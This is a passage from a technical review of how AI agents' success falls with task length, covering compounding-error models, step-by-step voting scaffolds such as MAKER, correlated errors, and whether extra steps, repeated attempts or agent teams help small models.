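If an agent has the same chance of failing at each step, doubling the length of a task squares its chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. At that constant failure rate, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25.

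Ord judged that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two, though he had made no formal statistical comparison. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one fails the whole task, and that the agents of early 2025 seldom recovered from mistakes. People did better on long tasks than his model predicted. Given their 50% success rate on tasks of an hour and a half, the model implied a rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

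In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. A reanalysis of METR's data had used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which can be written as

$$S(t)=2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}$$

With $k=1$, this is Ord's original model, in which the risk of failing stays constant. With $k$ below 1, the risk of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on. Every AI model had a $k$ below 1, typically about 0.6, and people had about 0.37. At ten times an agent's 50% horizon, the constant-risk model gives a success rate of 0.1%, while $k=0.6$ gives about 6%. At a tenth of the horizon, constant risk gives 93% and $k=0.6$ gives 84%.

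Agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life model implies, but are less reliable on short ones. The 99% horizon is less than a thousandth of the 50% horizon under the Weibull curve, compared with about a seventieth under the half-life model. The Weibull estimate is uncertain, because METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long.

A $k$ below 1 does not prove that agents become more reliable as they work. METR compared tasks of different lengths and did not track how the risk of failure changes within a run. Suppose an agent's risk of failure stays constant during each task but is higher on some tasks than on others. The high-risk tasks account for most of the early failures and the low-risk tasks for most of the successes at long lengths, so the combined success curve flattens as it would if the risk fell during each task. Ord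 warned of this in his first paper. METR's data also come mostly from frontier models, so they do not show whether small models have a different $k$.

### Uneven steps and uneven tasks

A more direct way to test whether errors are independent is to measure subtasks separately and then chain them. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) did this with simulated web services, where an agent might have to renew an expired login or correct a rejected request. Across 19 models, the average success rate was 93% on single subtasks. It was 74% on nine chains of 20 subtasks, leaving out two chains that no model completed. Multiplying the single-subtask rates would have predicted 41%.

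Part of this surplus comes from the grading. Wan and colleagues checked only the final result of a chain and the earlier results it depended on. Successful runs used a median of 14 tool calls for 20 subtasks, so agents must have skipped or combined some of the work. The other likely cause is that an agent that handles the early part of a chain tends to handle the rest. The experiment does not show how much each contributed.

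It did include a small model, gpt-oss-20b, which solved 88.2% of single subtasks against GPT-5.5's 94.9%. If these rates were multiplied over 20 subtasks, the models would score 8% and 35%. Across all eleven chains, they actually scored 56.4% and 72.7%. The gap grew from 7 points on single subtasks to 16 on chains, but the small model still scored far above 8%. With only eleven chains, the margins of error are wide and overlap.

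In repeated runs, leading models also tended to fail on the same tasks rather than at random. The GPT-5 agent always solved a third of METR's two-hour tasks and never solved another third. If a model had an independent 88% chance of success on every attempt, it would solve only 53% of tasks five times out of five. For the leading models in Wan and colleagues' test, the share of tasks solved five times out of five was only 2 to 4 points below the average success rate. GPT-5.4-mini, a cheaper model of undisclosed size, was much less consistent, with a gap of 26 points.

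Error rates also differ between steps of the same task. *LEAD* (2026) tested OpenAI's o4-mini on two puzzles. On the Tower of Hanoi, with up to 12 discs to move between pegs, its error rate was at most 8% on every step. On Checkers Jumping, where two sets of pieces must swap places, it made almost no errors on most steps but was wrong more than half the time on a few. On those steps it tended to make the same error on each attempt, so voting did not help. The hard steps varied from model to model.

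Average step accuracy doesn't show whether errors are concentrated in a few hard steps. A task with 99 steps at 99.9% accuracy and one at 40% has a 36% chance of success. Halving the error rate on the 99 easy steps raises that chance to 38%, while making the hard step as easy as the others raises it to 90%. If a small model fails because of a few such steps, a general improvement in its reliability will achieve little, but help with those steps could greatly raise its chance of success.

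Chen and colleagues call independent compounding "a useful null model", a baseline for comparison and not an established law. Much of the work they survey suggests that long runs tend to go either well or badly wrong. In Vending-Bench, where agents run a simulated vending-machine business, capable models made a profit in most runs. But every model had some runs in which it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, then got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly linked to the context window filling up.

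### Mistakes that agents repair

The formula assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, examined 2,518 agent runs, most of them with step-by-step labels. In software repair, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step, compared with 40.4% after a wrong one. In command-line work, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. This clustering fits self-conditioning, but hard tasks also produce consecutive wrong steps, so it doesn't prove that one error causes the next.

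After a first mistake, agents still completed the task in 30.5% of runs, with rates of 72% for software repair and 19% for terminal tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Software agents overlooked most of their own mistakes, but failing tests or error messages revealed them.

The software runs averaged 28 steps. By a rough calculation, an agent with a 3% chance of a mistake at each step would get through 43% of such runs without one. If it also recovered and completed 72% of the rest, it would succeed in 84% of runs overall. At the lower recovery rate from terminal tasks, it would succeed in 54%. Most of the models in the study were large, so a small model might recover less often from the same feedback.

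Feedback helps only if the agent acts on it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the history contained evidence against the error before the final failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The original fault typically appeared 18% of the way through. This suggests that early bad decisions caused the failures more than a gradual build-up of small errors did, although the fault may look earlier than it was because failed runs can continue long after it. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents notice such evidence and recover.

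### What the arithmetic can predict

Recovery can be added to the formula. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of steps on which a model makes a mistake, and $r$ the share of those mistakes that the model or its scaffold repairs before they do lasting damage. If mistakes are rare and independent, the 50% horizon is about

$$H_{0.5}\approx\frac{0.69}{\varepsilon(1-r)}$$

A small model with a 2% error rate per step lasts about 35 steps without repairs and about 173 if it repairs 80% of its errors. With those repairs, it outlasts a large model that has a 0.5% error rate and repairs nothing, which lasts about 139 steps. But if the large model also repairs 80% of its errors, it lasts about 693 steps, four times as long as the small model. Recovery can therefore make a small model capable of long tasks, but it doesn't reduce the large model's relative lead unless the small model benefits more from it.

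Within these limits, a model that gets one step in ten wrong and corrects none of its mistakes will almost never complete a task with a hundred steps that all have to be right. If a small model matches a larger one on short tests, that is also weak evidence that the two will match on long ones.

A score on single steps is not enough to fill in the formula. The error rate has to be measured late in a run, when the context contains the model's own mistakes, and the repair rate has to be measured with the scaffold people will actually use. Hard steps need separate attention, because a step the model always gets wrong stops the run however reliable the model is elsewhere. It is sounder to run the same model and scaffold several times on tasks of different lengths and measure how fast success falls, as comparisons of short and long software repairs have begun to do.

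## Can splitting a task and voting on each step cancel the errors?

A scaffold can correct mistakes without relying on the model to repair them, by asking for each step several times and using the answer that wins a vote before moving on. The best-known test of this idea is MAKER, a system described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). It used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, which got about one step in 450 wrong. By the compounding formula, that error rate gives a 50% horizon of about 315 steps. With voting, the system completed 1,048,575 steps in a row without an error.

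### One move per call

The task was the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs. A stack of discs has to move from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, and 20 discs take at least $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575. The technology company Cognizant, whose laboratory built MAKER with the University of Texas at Austin, describes earlier results in *Shattering the Illusion* (2025). It reports that Apple researchers had found that reasoning models of early 2025, such as Claude 3.7 in its thinking mode, failed completely beyond about eight discs, or 255 moves.

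MAKER handles each move in the same way:

1. The scaffold writes a fresh prompt containing the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the discs.
2. The model replies with the next move and the position it leads to.
3. A parser discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted, and the scaffold asks again.
4. The scaffold collects replies until one answer has $k$ more votes than any other. In the million-step run, $k$ was 3.
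5. The winning position goes into the prompt for the next move.

The strategy has two rules. If the last move did not involve the smallest disc, the model moves the smallest disc one peg clockwise. If it did, the model makes the only legal move that doesn't move the smallest disc. The model only has to apply a rule and copy out the new position correctly, so it never has to plan.

Each prompt leaves out the model's earlier replies, so self-conditioning can't build up. This may be why voting helped much more here than on Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, where the gain was marginal.

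The parser discards badly formatted replies instead of repairing them, because a formatting error often means the model's reasoning has already gone wrong. Long replies are a warning sign for the same reason. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. In one long reply, the model tried to move disc 2 out from under disc 1, failed to reconcile this with the rules, and repeated the same arguments until it ran out of tokens. The parser also rejects any position that doesn't contain each of the 20 discs exactly once. This check, which relies on the programmers' knowledge of the puzzle, stops some mistakes before the vote.

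### The odds of a vote

Suppose a reply is right with probability $p$, and all the wrong replies agree on one alternative, which is the worst case for a vote. If the right answer wins after $j$ wrong votes and $j+k$ right ones, that sequence of votes has probability $p^{j+k}(1-p)^j$. Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability $(1-p)^{j+k}p^j$. The first is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as the second, whatever $j$ is. The odds of a correct vote are therefore the odds of a single correct reply raised to the power $k$, which gives

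$$P(\text{right answer wins})=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

Raising this to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of completing the whole task without an error.

With $p=0.99$, the odds that a single reply is correct are 99 to 1. Requiring a lead of three votes raises them to 970,299 to 1, but the chance of completing a million steps without an error is still only about 36%. A lead of four raises the odds to about 96 million to 1 and that chance to about 99%. With $p=0.9$, the odds start at 9 to 1, and a lead of eight gives about a 98% chance of completing a million steps without an error.

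A step takes about $k/(2p-1)$ votes on average, which is roughly four in the 99% case and ten in the 90% case. A model that makes ten times as many mistakes therefore needs only about two and a half times as many calls, and can still be cheaper. Longer tasks need few extra votes per step. At $p=0.9$, raising the required lead by one vote allows a task nine times as long with the same reliability.

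The method depends on splitting the task finely. If a model with $p=0.9$ wrote 20 moves in each reply, only 12% of its replies would be entirely correct. The others would go wrong in many different places, and the scaffold would need many replies before one answer took a clear lead. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost grows exponentially with the number of steps per call.

Voting increases errors when a particular wrong answer is more likely than the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If voting continues until one answer leads by three votes, the right answer wins 23% of the time. With a required lead of ten votes, it wins less than 2% of the time.

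### A million moves

Before the full run, the team measured how often various models got a single step wrong and projected what a run with a 95% chance of success would cost.

| Model | Wrong replies | Lead needed | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | none suffices | – |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.2% | 3 | $3,500 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.4% | 12 | $71,200 |
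| Qwen3-235B | 23.4% | 15 | $11,500 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (671B) | 5.7% | 6 | $14,600 |
| Kimi K2 (1,000B) | 3.9% | 6 | $22,900 |

Model size explains little of the variation in error rates. The small model gpt-oss-20b made slightly fewer errors than Kimi K2, which has about 50 times as many parameters. But Llama-3.2-3B got every step wrong, so voting couldn't help it.

The team chose GPT-4.1 mini for the full run because its service was more reliable than the one hosting gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-4.1 mini, so the million-step result is still a projection for a model known to fit on one graphics card. The projection is plausible if gpt-oss-20b's errors are as independent as GPT-4.1 mini's.

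GPT-4.1 mini's errors were close to independent. In two runs over the same 10,000 steps, it got no step wrong in both runs. At its error rate, each run would contain about 22 mistakes, and these would have recurred if they were tied to particular steps. But in the full run, some steps had more repeated errors than chance would produce, and discarding long and badly formatted replies removed part of the excess.

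The slowest step took 18 rounds of voting. Both wrong answers came from the same misreading. The model mistook the bottom disc of a stack for the top one and moved it, which is illegal. The two answers differed only in where the disc went, so the wrong votes were split. The right answer won, but a few lines of code that checked whether a move was legal would have rejected both wrong answers without a vote.

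The run shows that a fairly weak model can reliably carry out a very long chain of steps, even though its own error rate would ruin an unaided attempt almost at once. For the method to work, someone must split the task into steps, each step must fit in a short prompt, and the model's errors must be largely independent. A program must also be able to tell when two answers are the same, which is easy for a list of discs but hard for two bug fixes written differently. A short program can solve the Tower of Hanoi with almost no compute, so the puzzle matters only as a stand-in for tasks whose steps need a language model's judgement, where these conditions are harder to meet.

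### When the votes agree on a mistake

The main published criticism concerns whether errors are independent. In *LEAD*, Denys Pushkin and Emmanuel Abbé applied the same one-move-per-call method, with a required lead of three votes, to Checkers Jumping. OpenAI's o4-mini completed 76% of runs with 11 pieces a side (143 moves), 16% with 12 (168 moves) and none with 13 (195 moves). GPT-5.2 completed every run with 14 pieces a side, none with 15, 96% with 16 and none with 17. Length can't explain this pattern, because the 16-piece puzzle has more moves than the 15-piece one. More likely, only some board sizes contain a step that the model usually gets wrong.

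Most of these errors were copying mistakes. On the hardest steps, the models typically dropped or added a checker in a long row of identical ones, which made the board the wrong length. A version of MAKER's warning-sign check would probably have caught these errors, because a parser that counted the checkers, as MAKER's counts the discs, would discard those boards before the vote. Pushkin and Abbé doubted that the check would catch systematic errors, and they left it out, so part of the failure came from a missing check. But someone has to know which check to write, and few real tasks have a rule as simple as a fixed number of pieces.

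Pushkin and Abbé's own remedy is to have the model reach a difficult step from different starting positions. Their scaffold first asks for several independent answers and accepts them if they all agree. Otherwise, the model writes eight moves from the current position and eight from the position before it. The scaffold discards any sequence that contradicts moves already made, then takes a majority vote among the rest on the current step. On GPT-5.2's hardest step with 15 pieces a side, the model was right half the time when it started at that step and every time when it started two moves earlier. With this method, GPT-5.2 completed every run with 15 or 16 pieces a side and 80% with 17, while o4-mini completed 76% with 13. The puzzle with 17 pieces a side took about 43 million tokens for 323 moves, compared with 2 million for ordinary voting.

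Shared mistakes also occur outside puzzles. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Repeated replies from one model would probably agree on their mistakes at least as often. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that even a thousand votes are equivalent to only about ten independent ones if the votes have a correlation of 0.1.

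*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a proposal for business use that combines decomposition with voting, nevertheless treats replies generated with different random seeds as independent. Voting on such replies may remove random slips, but not a misconception that every reply shares. Errors can also spread from one step to the next. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), about an agent that works out value-added tax, points out that a wrong classification can bias later decisions about the jurisdiction, the rate and any exemption. Even if each later step has its own vote, all the voters start from the same wrong classification.

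### Who finds the pieces?

Cognizant describes the MAKER run as "flawless execution of a known plan" and names planning as the next thing to decompose. Meyerson and colleagues began this work with multiplication, which language models do badly in a single reply. GPT-4.1 mini proposed several ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, each with a rule for combining the results. The same model voted on these proposals in separate calls, and the scaffold repeated the process on the simpler problems down to a fixed depth. With enough votes, the system solved all the test problems with two five-digit numbers and reached its 95% target on those with two six-digit numbers. This is weak evidence that the model could decompose an unfamiliar task, because ways of splitting up a multiplication are taught in school and will have appeared many times in its training data.

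*Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) suggests that decomposition is a separate skill. According to the paper, models have little tendency to break up long material well, because neither their original training nor later training as agents teaches them how. The paper therefore fine-tunes a model on artificial examples. The model learns to count something in a long document by handing out sections and adding up the tallies, and to follow a changing value by reading the sections in order and carrying the latest value forward. This training changes the model's weights, so it goes beyond inference-time amplification.

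*EffGen* (2026) describes a scaffold in which the same small model plans the task and does the work. The model lists the subtasks and notes which depend on which, and the scaffold runs the independent ones in parallel. This removes the need for a human planner or a larger model, but a planning mistake affects every step based on it. In 56 of the 95 failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again if restored to its earlier state. Voting on individual steps would have made the agent follow such a plan more reliably without correcting it.

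Some tasks can't be fully planned in advance. *Eureka* (2026), a system for scientific research, is based on the observation that an intermediate result can change how the rest of a task should be divided. The scaffold then has to revise the plan as it goes, and MAKER has no step that does this.

### Is the Tower of Hanoi a long task?

MAKER's million moves formed a chain in which a single uncorrected error would have spoiled the run. But METR judges whether a task is long-horizon by whether people could divide it into independent pieces, and by that test the puzzle is closer to a thousand short tasks than to one long one. Just before the largest disc moves, the other 19 must all be on the spare peg, and anyone who knows the puzzle can write down that position before making a single move. Two people could therefore work on the two halves at the same time, and if the halves were repeatedly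 divided in the same way, a thousand people could share the work. Meyerson and colleagues used the same property to measure error rates. Because they already knew the correct starting position for each step, they could give a model thousands of scattered steps at once.

Wang and colleagues instead call a task long-horizon when its outcome depends materially on retaining state, maintaining dependencies or recovering across repeated interactions. MAKER has to retain state, but the state is a list of 20 numbers that software copies from one prompt to the next. The plan never changes, and once a vote has settled a move, the system cannot go back and correct it. In METR's debugging example, by contrast, nobody could specify in advance what state the work would be in halfway through.

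## Do more steps or more attempts help small models in agentic tasks?

When a task can't be split into steps that can be voted on, extra computation can still go into one longer run or several separate runs. In 2026 experiments that compared the two directly, several runs usually did better.

### Raising the step limit

In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents*, Lee and Choi (2026) tested longer runs with agents that view the computer only through screenshots and act by clicking, typing or scrolling. They used UI-TARS-1.5-7B, OpenCUA-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters in total and about 3 billion active at a time. The agents attempted 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs in real desktop programs.

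Raising the limit from 15 steps to 100 barely changed success for most of the models. The Qwen models improved somewhat up to 50 steps and hardly at all beyond that, while token use kept growing. The higher limit mainly changed how runs failed. Fewer of the 30-billion-parameter model's runs ended at the step limit, but more ended with the model declaring an unfinished task complete. The extra steps did not make it better at judging whether a task was done.

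Showing the model earlier screenshots helped more. Success averaged about 18% when the prompt held only the current screenshot, and more than 25% when it also held the previous one. Without the previous screenshot, agents often kept clicking the same menu because they couldn't detect that the first click had worked. Success reached 28.6% with four earlier screenshots, but was 27.2% with eight, which also cost more to run.

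A second design divided the work between two models, one to plan the next action in words and one to turn that plan into a position on the screen. This agent used more tokens and succeeded less often than a single model, partly because the planner left out required fields or wrote actions in a form that the software couldn't read. Choosing among four candidate plans at each step recovered only part of the loss.

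Lee and Choi attribute the flat results to the models' limited reasoning, but they ran no large model under the same limits, so they can't separate the effect of model size from the difficulty of the tasks. Other small agents gain from extra steps. *MolmoWeb* (2026) describes web-browsing agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained on hundreds of thousands of recorded browsing runs. These agents improved consistently when the limit rose from 30 steps to 100. The same change raised the score of a larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, from 74.4% to 85.6% on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites.

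Extra steps can also help coding agents. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that raising the limit from 25 turns to 150 improved software repairs, because the agent could explore more of the repository and write more tests for its own changes. An agent can tell from a failing test that it hasn't finished, which it often can't tell from a screenshot.

### Long runs by larger models

Large models also reach a point where longer runs stop helping. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) introduces General AgentBench, which combines 496 tasks from seven existing benchmarks of search, coding, reasoning and tool use. The agent has access to the tools for every kind of task at once and has to choose the relevant ones. None of the ten models tested is known to fit on a consumer graphics card.

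The scaffold lengthened runs for five of the models by telling the model to keep working whenever it tried to stop, until the history reached a set length. Accuracy typically rose at first and then levelled off or fell, though sometimes it fell from the start. On search tasks, Qwen3-235B's accuracy rose until its history reached 112,000 tokens, but did not rise further between 112,000 and 128,000. Summarising the history or adding feedback from GPT-5 raised accuracy, but it still levelled off.

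Individual tasks switched between right and wrong as the budget grew. Li and colleagues suspect that a long history disrupts previously sound reasoning, although each budget used a fresh run, so some of the switching is chance. Their method also makes agents continue after they have the right answer, which gives them opportunities to spoil it. Lee and Choi's agents could stop at any time and often stopped too soon. A scaffold that simply forbids stopping would therefore prevent early stops but give agents more opportunities to spoil correct answers.

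Longer sessions don't always help, even when agents have a dependable score to work from. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the small model Qwen3.8-27B 12 demanding tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips, designing a structure and writing a computer-checkable mathematical proof. Each agent worked for 12 hours and could have its work scored automatically at any time. On a machine-learning task scored out of 100, agents averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. The researchers varied session length only on that task.

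### Starting again

Separate attempts used the same model's time much better. Suppose the scores of single attempts follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected best of $N$ independent attempts is then

$$\mu+\sigma a_N$$

where $a_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It grows slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, and is about 1.54 for ten attempts and 2.51 for a hundred. On the machine-learning task, single agents had a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8. The formula therefore predicts a best score of about 70 from ten agents and 82 from a hundred. The first nine extra agents add 18 points, and the next ninety add 12.

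Wang and colleagues slowed this levelling off by putting agents into teams of ten that shared a message board. A team averaged 79.0 on the same task, with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the formula predicts about 92 for the best of ten teams, which also total a hundred agents. In the actual runs, the best of ten teams beat the best of a hundred separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. The largest gain was on the mathematical proof, where single agents averaged 3.5 points out of 100, the best of a hundred reached 19.0 and the best team reached 54.8.

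Agents that shared solutions copied the best ones, which raised the average score but made a large team settle on one approach. One team of a hundred agents did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where the researchers tested the larger team. Adding a manager to assign work also lowered scores on all three tasks where they reported the comparison, because workers had to wait for instructions and could learn from each other only through the manager.

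Teams of Qwen3.8-27B agents could compete with a frontier model at equal cost. They got a higher best score than five runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol on four of eight tasks. On the proof, eight teams reached 52.0 and five GPT-5.6-sol agents reached 47.9, even though a single GPT-5.6-sol agent beat a single team. This is strong evidence that a small model can use test-time compute to make progress on long work. But this approach depends on a scorer that can grade every attempt, and running a hundred agents for 12 hours probably takes far more computation than one consumer graphics card can do in that time.

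The best way to divide a token budget into sessions depends on the task. A session can be too long to be worth continuing, but it can also be too short to make progress. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), coding agents had 100 million tokens to work on a shape-packing puzzle. Dividing the tokens among three sessions scored 264 points higher on Elo, a chess-style rating system, than using them all in one session, and 355 points higher than dividing them among ten.

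Fresh starts have a similar advantage in web browsing. In *MolmoWeb*, the 8-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 78.2% of WebVoyager tasks with a single run of up to 100 steps, and on 86.2% with three runs of up to 30 steps each. A new run helps when an early wrong click would have ruined the rest of the previous one. However, the same judge picked the best run and scored the benchmark, so the 86.2% is coverage, the share of tasks that at least one run solved, and a user without that judge would have a lower success rate.

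### Recognising a good run

Choosing among agent runs is harder than choosing among answers to a math problem because a run may contain dozens of commands and pages of output, and an incorrect fix can look complete.

On General AgentBench, going from one run to four raised coverage, the share of tasks solved by at least one run, by about half on average. Li and colleagues had the models judge their own runs, either one at a time or in pairs, and tried majority voting. None of these methods turned all of the extra coverage into correct final choices, and some did worse as the number of runs grew. Although GPT-5 was a stronger model, it was generally a poorer judge than the model that had produced the runs, and it sometimes rejected correct ones.

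Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding*, improved selection by comparing summaries instead of full transcripts. Their method also reuses what earlier runs learned:

1. The model makes 16 independent attempts at a task.
2. It writes a short summary of each attempt, covering what it tried, how far it got and what went wrong.
3. The scaffold pairs up the summaries, and the model votes eight times on which of each pair is better. The winners go on to the next round until four remain.
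4. The model makes 16 new attempts, each in a clean copy of the environment and with the four summaries in its prompt.
5. A second tournament picks one of the new attempts.

All five frontier models in the experiment improved without access to the benchmarks' tests, by 4 to 8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7 to 16 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. GPT-5 had the lowest starting score on both. It gained the most on SWE-bench, from 61.4% to 69.8%, and the least on Terminal-Bench, from 31.3% to 38.6%. Weaker models therefore did not consistently gain more or less than stronger ones, and the team tested no small models.

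Small models would probably struggle with this method on hard tasks. The new attempts succeeded less than 4% of the time when none of the four selected attempts was correct, compared with more than 90% when all four were. This is partly because the tasks on which all four attempts fail are also the hardest. But selection does matter. On 100 SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 69.9% to 75.1% when its new attempts used four randomly chosen summaries, and to 78.1% when they used the four chosen by the tournament. With the summary of only one earlier attempt, it reached 70.9%.

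### Agents that check one another

*ExComm* (2026) describes a scaffold that checks for mistakes during the runs, and it includes a test on a small model. Four agents work on the same problem, and each keeps a list of the facts it has established. After every step, a checking module compares the lists for contradictions. If one agent has recorded a date as 1994 and another as 1996, the module uses tools such as web search to find out which is right and sends the result only to those agents. They add it to their lists as a suggestion and keep the original entry, because the checker can be wrong. A second module redirects agents whose plans have become too similar.

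The method relies on agents making different mistakes. With four Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agents, 67% to 72% of errors contradicted something another agent had recorded, and only 6% to 14% were shared with other agents. This is more encouraging than the multiple-choice law test, where models usually agreed on the same wrong option. The difference may be that open-ended work offers many more ways to be wrong.

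The table shows results for a small model and a very large one on two benchmarks. On AIME, agents could run code. GAIA has three levels of increasing difficulty and also required web search and file handling. The shares of failures removed are calculated from the scores.

| Test | Qwen3.5-4B, one agent | With ExComm | Failures removed | Qwen3-235B, one agent | With ExComm | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
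| AIME 2024 | 76.9% | 87.8% | 47% | 80.6% | 89.7% | 47% |
| AIME 2025 | 60.0% | 75.8% | 40% | 69.7% | 83.1% | 44% |
| GAIA level 1 | 53.7% | 69.5% | 34% | 53.7% | 62.7% | 19% |
| GAIA level 2 | 38.8% | 49.8% | 18% | 39.7% | 50.2% | 17% |
| GAIA level 3 | 16.4% | 28.7% | 15% | 21.0% | 29.3% | 11% |

The small model gained at least as much from extra computation on GAIA as the large one, so having fewer parameters did not stop it from benefiting. For both models, extra computation removed a much smaller share of failures on the harder GAIA questions than on mathematics. This fits the sceptics' view that gains shrink on longer work, but the large model's gains shrank too. The GAIA figures are rough because levels 1 and 2 used only 50 questions. The two models also come from different generations, so their similar scores don't show that size is unimportant.

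Having four agents vote without communicating raised the small model's average across the five tests from 49.2% to 56.7%. Adding communication raised it to 62.3%, so voting alone accounted for more than half of the gain. Answers on both tests are short enough to vote on.

### Larger budgets for frontier models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *More compute, more capability* that raising agents' token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. Raising it to 5 million improved performance on difficult academic questions by about 22%.

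Longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, the institute compared the fewest tokens any agent used to succeed with the time a skilled person would need. Token use grew roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task ten times as long takes about five to ten times as many tokens. A task that would take a person an hour takes millions. A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and an agent that runs out of tokens can look as if it lacks the ability to do the task.

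Newer models gained more from the same increase in token budget. On short cybersecurity tasks, increasing the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million raised one recent model's 80% time horizon from about 40 minutes to about four hours. But on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, no model kept improving past its normal budget. AISI concludes that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its work, for instance by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent.

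These were all frontier models, so we can't assume small ones would gain as much. A small model probably needs at least about as many tokens for a task of a given length, since it is unlikely to finish with far fewer than the most efficient frontier agent. The advantage of newer models suggests that a weaker model would gain less from a larger budget, although an old frontier model and a new small one may be weak in different ways. A tight limit could also make a small model look worse than it is, but that wasn't the main problem for Lee and Choi's agents, which stopped even though they had room to continue.

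### When small models benefit from speed

Small models respond faster, an advantage that equal token budgets hide. *Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave models equal time instead. Six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters played four text adventure games on the same hardware. In these games, the player types a command, the game describes what happened, and progress earns points. The experiment added a delay of zero or about 2, 10 or 50 seconds to each of the game's replies.

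With no delay and 50 to 120 seconds to play, the 8-billion-parameter model scored highest on the game Detective, ahead of the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. On the other three games, the largest model had no significant lead. With the longest delay, every model made about the same number of moves, and the largest did best on all four games. The models with 4 billion parameters or fewer scored lower than the larger models at every delay.

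The 8-billion-parameter model won by making more moves. In a separate comparison, the team set time limits in proportion to each model's speed, so that all the models made a similar number of moves. The 32-billion-parameter model outscored the 8-billion one on all four games, for example by 14.4 points to 2.3 on Zork. In the comparison that the smaller model won, the team had also fine-tuned all the models on examples from larger models, so the result doesn't come from inference-time amplification alone.

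Extra time clearly helped in the games but hardly helped on four machine-learning tasks, where an agent had to write and train a predictive model. The first few versions of the code largely determined the final result on those tasks. Ma and colleagues suggest that exploring a game requires many rounds of interaction, whereas the machine-learning tasks depend more on the quality of the code.

### Feedback or length?

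These results seem to depend more on whether the models had an easy and reliable way to measure the quality of their work than on task length. Qwen3.8-27B's agents had such a measure, and more attempts kept improving their best score even though they worked for 12 hours at a time. On HealthBench, the models had no such measure, and extra computation stopped helping early even though an answer takes little time to write. Software repair follows the same pattern. In *Thinking Longer, Not Larger* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter model resolved 46% of SWE-bench Verified issues, more than some larger models of the time. Its scaffold used scoring models and executed code to abandon weak attempts early, although additional training also contributed.

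Feedback has to address the judgments an agent gets wrong. Lee and Choi's agents got a new screenshot after every click, but the screenshots seldom made clear whether the whole task was complete, and the agents kept misjudging this.

Feedback better explains why repeated attempts succeed than why longer runs do. Qwen3.8-27B had a scorer throughout, but doubling the length of its session added less than one point. The machine-learning agents in *Timely Machine* could also see their scores. An agent can see from its score that its approach is poor, but not what would work better. A fresh attempt may be more likely to find a better approach than a longer session in which the agent has already committed to its first idea.

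Task length still matters. Longer tasks use more tokens per attempt, so a fixed budget allows fewer attempts, and a small model may have almost no chance of success on each. None of these experiments varied feedback and length separately. A cleaner experiment would give small models software repairs of several lengths, hide the tests in half of the runs, and measure whether the gains from extra computation shrank as repairs got longer or when the tests were hidden.

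## Which failures of small models can a scaffold repair?

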